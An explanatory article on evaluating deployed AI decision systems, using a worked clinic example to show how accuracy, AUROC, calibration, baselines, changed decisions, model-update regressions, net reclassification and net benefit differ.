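# Benchmark scores and the decisions a deployed AI system changes

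## What a test score averages and what a deployment changes

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers. Developers run an AI system on it and report one number, such as the share of cases the system got right. This score is often the first thing a prospective user learns about the system. A hospital or bank thinking of deploying a system that scores well also needs to know what will change once it is in use.

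The effect of an AI system on decisions depends on how often it is right, how often it disagrees with the baseline, and how much better or worse the resulting decisions are. The baseline is the decisions people would make without the system, usually with the tools they already have. Judging whether decisions are better or worse requires first saying how bad each kind of mistake is. A system that is right 95% of the time and matches the doctor on every patient changes no decisions, though it may save the doctor some time. Even if the system is right less often than the doctor, it can still be worth having if it catches patients the doctor misses and missing them does serious harm.

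A system changes a decision when the case would have been decided differently without it. The change is beneficial when a right decision replaces a wrong one, and harmful when a wrong decision replaces a right one. Medical researchers have done much of the careful work on this because they often have to decide whether a new test should replace an old one. An imaginary clinic makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

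### A thousand patients

Suppose 1,000 patients visit a clinic and 100 of them have an illness that needs treatment. The clinicians find 70 of the 100 and treat 135 healthy people by mistake. An AI system that answers only yes or no finds 80 and wrongly flags 270 healthy people. Treating nobody and treating everybody are two rules that take no skill, and they serve as baselines.

| | Ill, treated | Ill, missed | Healthy, treated | Healthy, left alone | Accuracy |
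|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 70 | 30 | 135 | 765 | 83.5% |
| AI system | 80 | 20 | 270 | 630 | 71.0% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 90.0% |
| Treat everybody | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 10.0% |

Accuracy is the share of all patients who were either ill and treated or healthy and not treated. Treating nobody is the most accurate policy in the table, even though it leaves every ill patient untreated. Its accuracy is 6.5 percentage points higher than the clinicians' and 19 points higher than the system's.

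Sensitivity and specificity show where this odd ranking comes from. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that a decision-maker finds, 70% for the clinicians and 80% for the system. Specificity is the share of healthy patients left alone, 85% for the clinicians and 70% for the system. Prevalence is the share of patients who are ill, here 10%. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, with prevalence setting the weights:

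accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

The system's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.71. At 10% prevalence, specificity gets nine times the weight of sensitivity, so a rule that calls every patient healthy would score 0.90. These weights depend on which patients happened to come to the clinic, and nobody chose them. If more than 60% of the patients were ill, the system would be more accurate than the clinicians, even with no change in the sensitivity or specificity of either.

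Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer a condition is, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by calling everyone low risk. The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard breast screening, provides an example. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Few people would call that gain in sensitivity trivial, but it raises overall accuracy by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, because only seven or eight women in every 1,000 had a cancer to find. Overall accuracy was a little above 98% in both groups, whereas recalling no one for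 further tests would have been more than 99% accurate.

A patient whom the system has flagged will want to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill. In the table, it is 80 out of 350 (23%) for the system and 70 out of 205 (34%) for the clinicians. This value also changes with prevalence. At a referral centre where half the patients are ill, the same sensitivities and specificities would give 73% for the system and 82% for the clinicians, so a predictive value from one hospital may be very inaccurate for another.

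Many systems give a probability instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold for acting. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on that choice. It is the chance that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking. Yes/no answers produce many ties, and if each tie counts as half, the system in the table has an AUROC of 0.75 and the clinicians 0.775. Treating nobody has an AUROC of 0.5, which is lower than both.

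AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91 in a set of 894 women. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but a doctor following the model would then advise against extensive surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk.

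Such a change destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the imaginary clinic, 23% of flagged patients and 3% of unflagged ones are ill. If the system reported those figures as its predicted probabilities, it would be well calibrated. If it reported 90% and 10% instead, its accuracy and AUROC would stay the same, but the probabilities would mislead anyone who took them literally.

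There were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected this underestimate, the probabilities matched the observed rates better, but accuracy fell. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10% for this decision, and the higher probabilities put more women above it, which caught more cancers but added an even larger number of false alarms. Accuracy gives one cancer caught and one false alarm equal weight, whereas a surgeon who operates at a 10% risk accepts several false alarms to catch one cancer.

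In the clinic's table, the system finds ten more ill patients than the clinicians do and treats 135 more healthy ones. Accuracy combines these into a net 125 more mistakes. Finding the ten extra patients may justify the extra treatment if it is a week of cheap tablets, but probably not if it is major surgery. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, observe that it isn't clear how high sensitivity, specificity or AUROC would have to be to justify using a model. Their own measure, net benefit, requires an explicit exchange rate between the two kinds of error.

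### The job the system is given

The table compares the system and the clinicians as alternatives, but the clinic will often want both. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, distinguish medical tests that replace an existing test, tests that come before it to decide who needs it (triage), and tests that come after it (add-on). Similarly, an AI system can replace a decision-maker, choose which cases a person sees, or assist a person who still makes the decision.

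The same yes/no system would produce quite different results in these roles. As a replacement, it finds 80 ill patients and raises 270 false alarms. If it chooses cases instead, the clinicians see only the 350 patients it flags. Assuming they judge those patients as they would have anyway, they find at most 70 of the ill, and as few as 50 if they would have caught all 20 ill patients the system sent home. They raise at most 135 false alarms, and 650 patients don't need to see a clinician. If the system assists, and the clinicians treat anyone whom either they or the system would flag, they find between 80 and 100 of the ill, with between 270 and 405 false alarms. Real clinicians would take some of the advice and ignore the rest, so the actual result could fall outside those ranges.

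So the cases worth checking depend on the test's role. The Ottawa ankle rules, a simple checklist for suspected fractures, aren't expected to be more accurate than an X-ray, but they let patients who test negative skip it. For a triage test like this, Bossuyt and colleagues would look at the patients it clears but the existing test would have caught. For an add-on, they would look at the patients it flags after the existing tests have cleared them. These patients may be a small fraction of any test set, and an average over the whole set can hide them.

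*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from September 2026, describes studies of all three arrangements. In ScreenTrustCAD, an AI replaced one of two radiologists, and cancer detection was at least as good (a ratio of 1.04). In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, an AI assisted a single radiologist, and detection was 5.70 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without it. MASAI combined two roles. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. Detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, and the reading workload fell by 44%. The review pools the three results into a detection ratio of 1.13 but advises against using that figure because the trials addressed different questions.

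A system's role can also change while the model stays the same. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription, so the AI is an assistant. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews decisions only after they are made, and later checks a weekly sample. By then the AI has replaced the prescriber for most patients, but a test score from before the launch would be the same at every stage.

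### Compared with what

A sensitivity of 70% is less impressive if existing tests also find 70% of patients, an example from *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*. The baseline for comparison can be people working unaided, though that is rarer in practice than in experiments. More often it is people with their existing tools, or an older model that the new one would replace. It can also be what Van Calster and colleagues call the default decision, which is the one a clinician would make without any predictive information, such as operating on everyone. Sometimes there is no existing practice to replace. *Targeted test evaluation*, a framework for designing accuracy studies, has a separate category for tests that create a new pathway, such as screening for a disease that nobody currently screens for.

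The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion about whether to deploy a system. Compared with the clinicians, the system in the table would find ten more ill patients and lead to treatment for 135 more healthy people. In a clinic that treats nobody, it would lead to treatment for 80 ill patients and 270 healthy people. In a clinic that treats everybody, it would miss 20 ill patients who now get treatment and spare 630 healthy people treatment they don't need. The system's accuracy is 71% in all three cases.

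Studies are often vague about what care the control group received. *Systematic review of the effects of care* covers 27 studies of care with and without diagnostic prediction rules, and in 18 of them the control group received care described as "clinicians' assessment" or "usual care". Usual care may differ greatly between a teaching hospital and a rural practice, so an improvement over usual care at one is weak evidence of an improvement at the other.

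In Utah's other prescribing pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions since January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) uses a specific baseline to consider whether the state should require the AI to have access to the patient's full health record. It compares the advantages of that access with the information American prescribers routinely have when they decide on renewals. This baseline is reasonable, because an ideal prescriber with a complete chart would be much harder to match and fewer patients would recognise one from their own care.

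The early results from that pilot are harder to interpret. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the physicians' decisions are the baseline, agreement measures how rarely the AI would change a decision. The AI would have renewed against the physician's judgement in six or seven of every 100 requests, and the agreement rate doesn't show who was right. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they had seen the AI's recommendation before they gave their opinion. High agreement is still reassuring if the aim is to do the same job faster. But for a patient who would otherwise have run out of tablets while waiting for an appointment, the baseline is no renewal, and the physicians' opinions don't measure the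 difference from that.

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same cases under the other arrangement. It usually can't be observed for a single patient, because someone treated at the clinic with AI can't also be treated at the clinic without it, but researchers can estimate it for a group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a benchmark evaluation, which compares a model's outputs with a fixed test set and typically involves no human subjects, from a randomised trial, which assigns people to conditions with and without AI access and measures the effect. A benchmark has no second arm to provide a baseline. Its answer key gives the right answer to each case, but the baseline is what people would have answered without AI, which may already be right.

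### From score to outcome

A system with a good score makes people better off only if several other conditions hold. The system must change decisions. The errors it removes must matter more than the errors it introduces. People must follow its advice, at least when the advice is good (uptake). And the changed decisions must lead to better outcomes, which they won't if, for example, the treatment doesn't work. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm the patients whose treatment it guides even if it has strong discrimination or calibration after deployment.

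Radiologists have a version of this chain in Fryback and Thornbury's 1991 scheme, whose six levels run from technical performance and diagnostic accuracy through changes in diagnosis and treatment to patient outcomes and costs to society. Success at any one level is necessary but not sufficient. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) used an adapted form of the scheme to sort the evidence published up to March 2023 on 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe. It found no peer-reviewed evidence for 34% of the products, and for another 35% the evidence stopped at feasibility or accuracy. Only 31% had at least one paper on whether the product changed a diagnosis, a treatment, an outcome or a cost.

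## Counting the decisions that change

An evaluator can find the decisions a system would change by giving the same cases to the system and to the people who decide them now, then sorting the cases by who got each one right.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | Both right | Harmful change |
| Human wrong | Beneficial change | Both wrong |

The labels describe what happens if the system's answer replaces the human's. The top row adds up to the human's accuracy and the left column to the system's. Both totals include the cases that both got right, so these cancel when one total is subtracted from the other:

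system accuracy − human accuracy = rate of beneficial changes − rate of harmful changes

Two accuracies therefore determine how many more beneficial changes there are than harmful ones, but not how many there are of each. Suppose the human is right on 850 of 1,000 cases and the system on 900. Beneficial changes must outnumber harmful ones by 50. At one extreme, the system corrects 50 of the human's mistakes and makes no new ones, so 50 decisions change. At the other, all 100 of the system's mistakes are on cases the human got right, and it corrects all 150 of the human's mistakes, so 250 decisions change. In general, if the human's accuracy h and the system's accuracy s add up to at least 1, the share of changed decisions lies between |s − h| and the combined error rate, (1 − h) + (1 − s).

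If the human's mistakes and the system's were unrelated, there would be 135 beneficial changes and 85 harmful ones. But their mistakes often coincide because some cases are hard for both. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that errors in people's predictions were positively correlated with errors in large language models' predictions. In a yes/no task, the same pattern would mean fewer beneficial changes and fewer harmful ones.

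For yes/no decisions, the rates of beneficial and harmful changes depend only on the accuracy gap and how often the human and the system disagree. The rate of beneficial changes is half the sum of the disagreement rate and the accuracy gap, and the rate of harmful changes is half their difference. If the system gets 50 more of the 1,000 cases right than the human does, and the two disagree on 150, there are 100 beneficial changes and 50 harmful ones. Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a hospital can do it by running the system on its own patients without showing clinicians the output. With more than two possible answers, these formulas can fail because some disagreements only swap one wrong answer for another.

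### Two systems and one reviewer

Suppose again that the human is right on 850 of 1,000 cases, and that two systems are available. System A corrects 60 mistakes and makes 10 right decisions wrong. System B corrects 120 mistakes and makes 90 right decisions wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Beneficial changes | 60 | 120 |
| Harmful changes | 10 | 90 |
| Gain if the system replaces the human | 50 | 30 |
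| Gain if a reviewer filters the changes | 52 | 90 |

A has the better score and is the better replacement. The last row assumes a reviewer who accepts 90% of the beneficial changes and 20% of the harmful ones. This reviewer makes 54 corrections and 2 new mistakes with A, and 108 corrections and 18 new mistakes with B. The reviewer rejects most of B's errors and keeps nearly all of its corrections, while A has far fewer corrections to accept.

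The ranking depends on how well the reviewer can tell beneficial changes from harmful ones. B stays ahead as long as the reviewer accepts harmful changes less than three-quarters as often as beneficial ones. A reviewer who accepted half of each kind would gain 25 from A and 15 from B. The rates of 90% and 20% are invented, and real reviewers may be much less discerning.

Even a system that is less accurate than the human can be the better adviser. A system that corrected 100 mistakes but made 150 right decisions wrong would have an accuracy of 80%, so it should not replace the human. But the first reviewer would gain 60 right decisions from its advice, more than from A's.

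### The cost of a disagreement

These gains leave out the reviewer's time. A contradicts the human 70 times and B 210 times, and someone has to sort out each disagreement. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, include this cost in the expected loss for each case:

expected loss = p × loss from the system's answer + (1 − p) × loss from the human's answer + α if the two answers differ

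The chance that the person accepts the advice is p, and α is the burden of resolving one contradiction, measured in wrong decisions. If resolving ten contradictions is as bad as making one wrong decision, α is 0.1, and the net gain is 45 for A and 69 for B. Once α exceeds about 0.27, A is the better choice. Above 0.43, B is worse than having no system, and above 0.74 so is A. Such burdens can limit how widely a practice is used. Having two radiologists read every image improves accuracy, but Wolczynski and colleagues note that concerns about cost have kept it from wide use in the United States.

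They also built an adviser, TeamRules, designed to minimise this loss for a particular expert and to stay silent when its advice isn't likely to be worth the interruption. In one test on heart disease data, they simulated an expert who diagnosed 90% of men and 60% of women correctly but was almost certain of every diagnosis. TeamRules improved the results, and 65% of its advice that contradicted the expert was about women, though most of the patients were men. A conventional adviser trained for accuracy contradicted the expert more often and was right less often when it did. The expert would have been better off without it.

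In the simulations, conventional advisers sometimes did harm despite being more accurate than the expert, and TeamRules sometimes helped even when it used a type of model that couldn't match the expert's accuracy. The experts' willingness to take advice was also simulated, based on earlier behavioural research, so these results are better evidence that such reversals can happen than of how often they do.

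### What the system adds to what people know

This reasoning is older than modern AI. In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard defined the value of information as the expected result of the best decision with the information, minus the expected result of the best decision without it. By this definition, even accurate information is worth nothing if it could not change the decision. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of evidence, which he called an experiment, is at least as useful as another for every possible decision if and only if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. For many pairs of sources, neither can reproduce the other this way, so which one is better depends on the decision, but a single score ranks them the same way for every decision.

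Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, apply the idea to a person who gets help from an AI. They write v(S) for the largest reduction in expected loss that a source S makes possible, compared with deciding on no information. If H is what the person knows and A is the AI's output, the marginal value of the AI is

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

This is the value of having both, minus the value of what the person already has. It can be much smaller than v(A), the AI's value on its own. An AI that finds the same things in an X-ray as an expert radiologist may be valuable to a nurse but nearly worthless to the radiologist.

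In their model, the AI's estimate quickly loses value as its evidence overlaps with the forecaster's. Suppose a forecaster is estimating a quantity and measures loss by squared error. With no evidence, the expected loss is 1. The forecaster's own estimate reduces it to 0.5, as does the AI's estimate alone. Combining the two reduces it to 0.33 if they draw on entirely separate evidence, 0.43 if the forecaster already has half of the AI's evidence, and 0.49 if the overlap is 90%. The AI is equally good in all three cases, but its marginal value falls from 0.17 to 0.07 to 0.01.

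Marginal value can also be larger than standalone value. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the ill and 1% of the healthy, and they rely on unrelated evidence. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people far outnumber the ill. Flags from both mean an 83% chance. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither flag alone would change the decision, so the AI's standalone value is zero. Using both would lead to treatment for 490 ill people and about 100 healthy ones in every million.

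The four cells would not capture this gain. The doctor and the AI would each decide against treatment on their own, so those 490 patients would all count as cases that both got wrong. The table is complete only when people either follow a recommendation or reject it. People who treat the system's output as one more piece of evidence can also correct mistakes that they and the system would each have made alone.

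Improving a system's standalone accuracy may therefore add little or nothing when a reviewer checks its changes. Suppose the developers of system B raise its accuracy from 88% to 94% by cutting harmful changes from 90 to 30, which improves the system only on cases the human already got right. The gain from replacing the human with the system triples, from 30 to 90 correct decisions. With the first reviewer, the gain rises only from 90 to 102, and a reviewer who already rejected every harmful change would gain nothing. If the system instead reaches 94% by correcting all 150 of the human's mistakes and spoiling 60 right decisions, the first reviewer's gain rises from 90 to 123.

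Marginal value is an upper limit on the actual gain from an AI, because it assumes that people make the best possible use of the AI's output. Amin and colleagues show that, for common measures of loss, the actual gain equals the marginal value minus a penalty for misuse, which can exceed the marginal value. In the forecasting example with 90% overlap, a forecaster who mistook the AI's estimate for independent confirmation would have a loss of 0.53, slightly worse than the 0.5 without the AI. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports a large shortfall in an experiment where a flickering face was one of the cues. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available for the task, and unaided human decisions contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions reached only 30%.

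Making the best use of an AI also requires knowing how reliable it is. Byun and Wilder show that someone who knows this exactly can benefit from any information that isn't redundant. Someone who knows only that the AI is better than nothing can be sure of a gain if its errors are negatively correlated with their own. As the errors become more positively correlated, the same guarantee requires a better AI or a worse human. In Byun and Wilder's tests, telling language models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

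The same logic applies when the AI goes first and human judgement is the expensive addition. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, had language models rate ten aspects of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and worked out which aspects most needed a human rating as well. The size of the gap between the AI's ratings and the humans' was a poor guide, because a consistent gap, such as AI ratings that are always one point too high, is easy to correct. Human ratings helped most where they varied in ways the AI's ratings didn't and this variation helped predict the paper's overall score. Human ratings of three aspects gave predictions almost as accurate as human ratings of all ten. But a language model had extracted those human ratings from existing reviews, which probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice.

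### When a headline score is enough

The system with the higher accuracy is the better choice if it fully replaces the human, all mistakes are equally bad, and the test cases resemble the cases it will handle in use. The human's accuracy then matters for deciding whether to use either system, but not for choosing between them.

The comparison of A and B shows what happens without full replacement. In another simulation by Wolczynski and colleagues, missing a case of heart disease counted three times as much as a false alarm. TeamRules increased the expert's total errors by about 18%, but it was still worth having because it prevented 70% of the missed cases. A system that does well on cases that are common in the test set and badly on rare ones will lose its advantage in a clinic where those rare cases are common.

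A headline score is also informative when a system makes no harmful changes. The gap in accuracy is then the rate of beneficial changes, and a reviewer should accept every one of them. The system reduces harm no matter how serious each kind of mistake is, although the size of the benefit still depends on which mistakes it corrects. A set of unsolved mathematics problems automatically meets this condition, since nobody has a right answer that the system could change to a wrong one. Elsewhere the condition is hard to meet, and new versions of a model often make harmful changes even when the old version is the baseline.

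### Updates that break what worked

The four cells also describe a model update if the old version takes the human's place. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions to two small open models, Qwen 2.5 and its successor Qwen 3. Qwen 2.5 answered 1,245 correctly. Qwen 3 got 365 of those wrong but correctly answered about 430 that Qwen 2.5 had missed, so accuracy rose by only 2.1 percentage points. On primary-school arithmetic problems, Qwen 3 got wrong only 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly.

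Some of the 365 were probably lucky guesses the first time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) addressed this by asking each version the same 2,000 questions ten times. Between the same two Qwen models, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of questions reliably better and 12.7% reliably worse. The 12.7% is weak evidence of real deterioration, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many deteriorations. In an update of another small model, Llama 3, both the improvements and the deteriorations exceeded chance. For that update, Cacioli also checked the usual method of asking each question once. A quarter of the changes it flagged were noise, and it missed 42% of the reliable ones, so counts like 365 are rough.

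The losses varied by subject. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, while Llama 3.1 got worse in physics. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its average score could have got a worse tool.

These models are small and no longer recent, but newer commercial ones show the same pattern. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested successive models on judging how relevant a text is to a search query, using human grades as the answer key. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly. Some updates also lowered average agreement with the human grades. With one set of instructions, agreement fell from 56% for GPT-4o Mini to 36% for GPT-5 Mini, while with another it rose from 39% to 45%.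 An organisation that tuned its instructions for an older model would have to test them again.

New errors do extra damage when people have learned where to trust the old version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, define an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. The Qwen update's compatibility is about 71% on multiple-choice questions. In the 2019 study, paid participants played a game in which an AI helped them spot defective objects. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and players could always work out the answer themselves for no reward. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as failing on blue squares. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Players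 did better if the update added no new errors. If it introduced a new kind of error, they did worse than players whose AI hadn't improved, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

The reviewer from the earlier example could have the same problem. If an update to system B cut its harmful changes from 90 to 70, its accuracy would rise from 88% to 90%. But if the remaining 70 were in cases where the reviewer had learned to trust the system, the reviewer might accept 60% of them instead of 20%, and the gain would drop from 90 to 66.

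One remedy is to send the riskiest cases back to the old version, but those cases are hard to identify. Among questions that the old version had right, Sheng and Lu could use the new version's confidence to predict quite well which answers would break, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 on the multiple-choice questions. In real use nobody knows which old answers were right, and without that information the AUROCs fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. When they sent 10% of cases back to the old version in three updates, only one showed a clear gain in accuracy. Bansal and colleagues suggest penalising new errors during training instead, which made updates more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy.

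### Net reclassification

Medical statisticians have long counted changed cases when they compare an old risk model with a new one. A reclassification table shows how many patients move from one risk category to another. As *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* points out, it also matters whether the moves are accurate. In 2008 Pencina and colleagues proposed a summary of these moves, the net reclassification index (NRI):

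NRI = (share of ill patients moved up − share moved down) + (share of healthy patients moved down − share moved up)

With a single threshold for treatment, each bracket is the rate of beneficial changes minus the rate of harmful ones. The first bracket, for ill patients, is the change in sensitivity, and the second, for healthy patients, is the change in specificity. In the imaginary clinic with 100 ill and 900 healthy patients, replacing the clinicians with the AI system would raise sensitivity by 0.10 and lower specificity by 0.15, giving an NRI of −0.05.

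The main objection is that this sum ignores how much harm each error does. Reclassifying one ill patient changes the index by 1/100 and reclassifying one healthy patient changes it by 1/900, so finding one ill patient counts as much as correctly clearing nine healthy ones. As with accuracy, the weights depend on prevalence.

*External validation of EPIC’s Risk of Unplanned Readmission model, the LACE+ index* tested two models that predict which patients will unexpectedly return to hospital, LACE+ and Epic's, against SQLape, a model already in use in Switzerland. Their NRIs were almost identical, at 0.042 for LACE+ and 0.043 for the Epic model. The parts for patients who returned and patients who didn't were +1% and +3% for LACE+, and +72% and −67% for the Epic model. If 100 of 1,000 patients returned, the Epic model would move a net 72 of them and a net 605 of the others into higher risk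 categories. LACE+ would move a net 1 of the returning patients up and a net 29 of the others down. The two models would have very different effects at a hospital that offers expensive follow-up care to high-risk patients.

*Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes another version of the index, which compares predicted risks directly instead of sorting them into categories. A rise from 1.0% to 1.1% then counts as a move, although it would rarely change what a doctor does. Pepe and colleagues showed in 2015 that the NRI also tends to be positive for markers that carry no information, even on fresh test data. A weighted version accounts for the benefit or harm of each kind of move, but to use it someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more illness.

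## Weighing errors with threshold probability and net benefit

A doctor's threshold probability is the lowest probability of illness at which they would treat a patient. It implies how many healthy people they would treat unnecessarily to catch one more illness. Few doctors could give that number offhand, and most would find the threshold easier to state.

### From a threshold to a weight

Let B be the benefit of treating someone who is ill, compared with not treating them, and let H be the harm of treating someone who is healthy. If a patient has a probability p of being ill, the expected benefit of treatment is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. A doctor whose threshold is p is indifferent at exactly that probability, so

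p × B = (1 − p) × H, and therefore H/B = p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds of the threshold probability. For a doctor who treats when the risk of illness is 10% or above, it is 0.1/0.9, so one unnecessary treatment is one-ninth as bad as one missed illness. At a threshold of 5%, an unnecessary treatment is one-nineteenth as bad, and at 50% the two errors are equally bad.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit this rule to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer and write it as p = 1/(1 + B/H). In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer applied the same reasoning to a doctor who can order a test first. They derived two threshold probabilities of disease. Below the lower one the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile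 only between the two, because elsewhere the result couldn't change the decision, or wouldn't change it often enough to justify the test's risks.

The threshold depends partly on people's values and partly on effects that drug trials can measure. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of the people who take it a side effect that is just as bad. For someone with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect. The benefit and harm are equal, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

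### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin built a measure of performance on this weight in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Net benefit (NB) counts the ill patients treated (true positives, TP) and subtracts the healthy patients treated (false positives, FP), after multiplying the latter by the odds of the threshold:

NB = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of all patients, treated or not. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) traces the idea of subtracting losses from profits back at least to the philosopher Charles Peirce in the 1880s. Peirce's version requires actual values for the profit and the loss, whereas net benefit requires only their ratio.

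In the imaginary clinic, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The clinicians treat 70 of them and 135 healthy people, so at a 10% threshold their net benefit is 0.070 − 0.135/9 = 0.055. The AI system flags 80 ill patients and 270 healthy ones, which gives 0.080 − 0.270/9 = 0.050. Treating everybody gives 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0, the same as treating nobody.

| Threshold | Clinicians | AI system | Treat everybody | Treat nobody |
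|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.036 | 0.013 | −0.125 | 0 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.055 is as good as finding 55 ill people among the 1,000 without treating any healthy ones. The highest possible value is the prevalence, 0.1 here, which only a perfect decision-maker would reach.

Ranking decision-makers by accuracy is equivalent to ranking them by net benefit at a 50% threshold, where each false positive cancels one true positive. The unweighted net reclassification index with a single cut-off also implicitly uses a threshold, equal to the prevalence. In the clinic, the threshold and the prevalence are both 10%, so multiplying the index of −0.05 by the prevalence gives the −0.005 difference in net benefit between the system and the clinicians.

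### Current practice as the comparison

At a 10% threshold, the AI system does comfortably better than treating everybody or treating nobody, but worse than the clinic's current clinicians. Replacing them with the system would lose the equivalent of five ill patients found per 1,000. Researchers who compared the system only with treating everybody and treating nobody, as many do, would conclude that it is useful. At a 5% threshold, the system would be slightly better than the clinicians.

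Only the changed decisions matter for this comparison. Suppose the system finds 25 ill patients whom the clinicians miss, and misses 15 whom they find. It also flags 200 healthy people whom they would leave alone, and clears 65 whom they would treat. These figures match the totals in the table and amount to 305 changed decisions. The other 695 patients get the same treatment either way and cancel out:

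change in NB = [(ill newly treated − ill newly missed) − (healthy newly treated − healthy newly spared) × p/(1 − p)] / n

At 10% this is (10 − 135/9)/1,000, or −0.005. To calculate only the difference, an evaluator needs the true diagnosis for just the 305 patients on whom the clinicians and the system disagree. That could save a lot of money where confirming a diagnosis takes a biopsy or years of follow-up.

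Sometimes current practice is one of the defaults. Urologists have routinely offered a biopsy to men with high levels of prostate specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, although most of these men don't have an aggressive cancer. Vickers and colleagues (2016) imagine a new blood marker tested on 100 such men, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. Using the marker to decide whom to biopsy would miss three cancers and spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy. At a 10% threshold, sparing 25 men a biopsy is worth as much as finding 25/9, or about 2.8, cancers. The marker misses three, so using it is slightly worse than offering everyone a biopsy.

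### Drawing and reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against threshold probability, so that people with different thresholds can use the same graph. For a model that gives probabilities, the threshold determines both which patients the model flags and how much weight false positives get. An analyst picks a threshold, flags every patient whose predicted risk is at least that high, counts the true and false positives, calculates net benefit, and repeats this for other thresholds.

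Suppose the clinic also has a risk model. It predicts a 1% risk for 500 patients, 6% for 250, 16% for 125, 40% for 75 and 60% for 50, and in every group the share of patients who are ill matches the predicted risk.

| Threshold | Ill, treated | Healthy, treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 405 | 0.074 |
| 10% | 80 | 170 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 60 | 65 | 0.044 |

The risk model has a higher net benefit than the clinicians or the yes/no system at all three thresholds, partly because it can flag fewer people as the threshold rises. The yes/no system flags the same 350 people at every threshold, so its net benefit falls faster.

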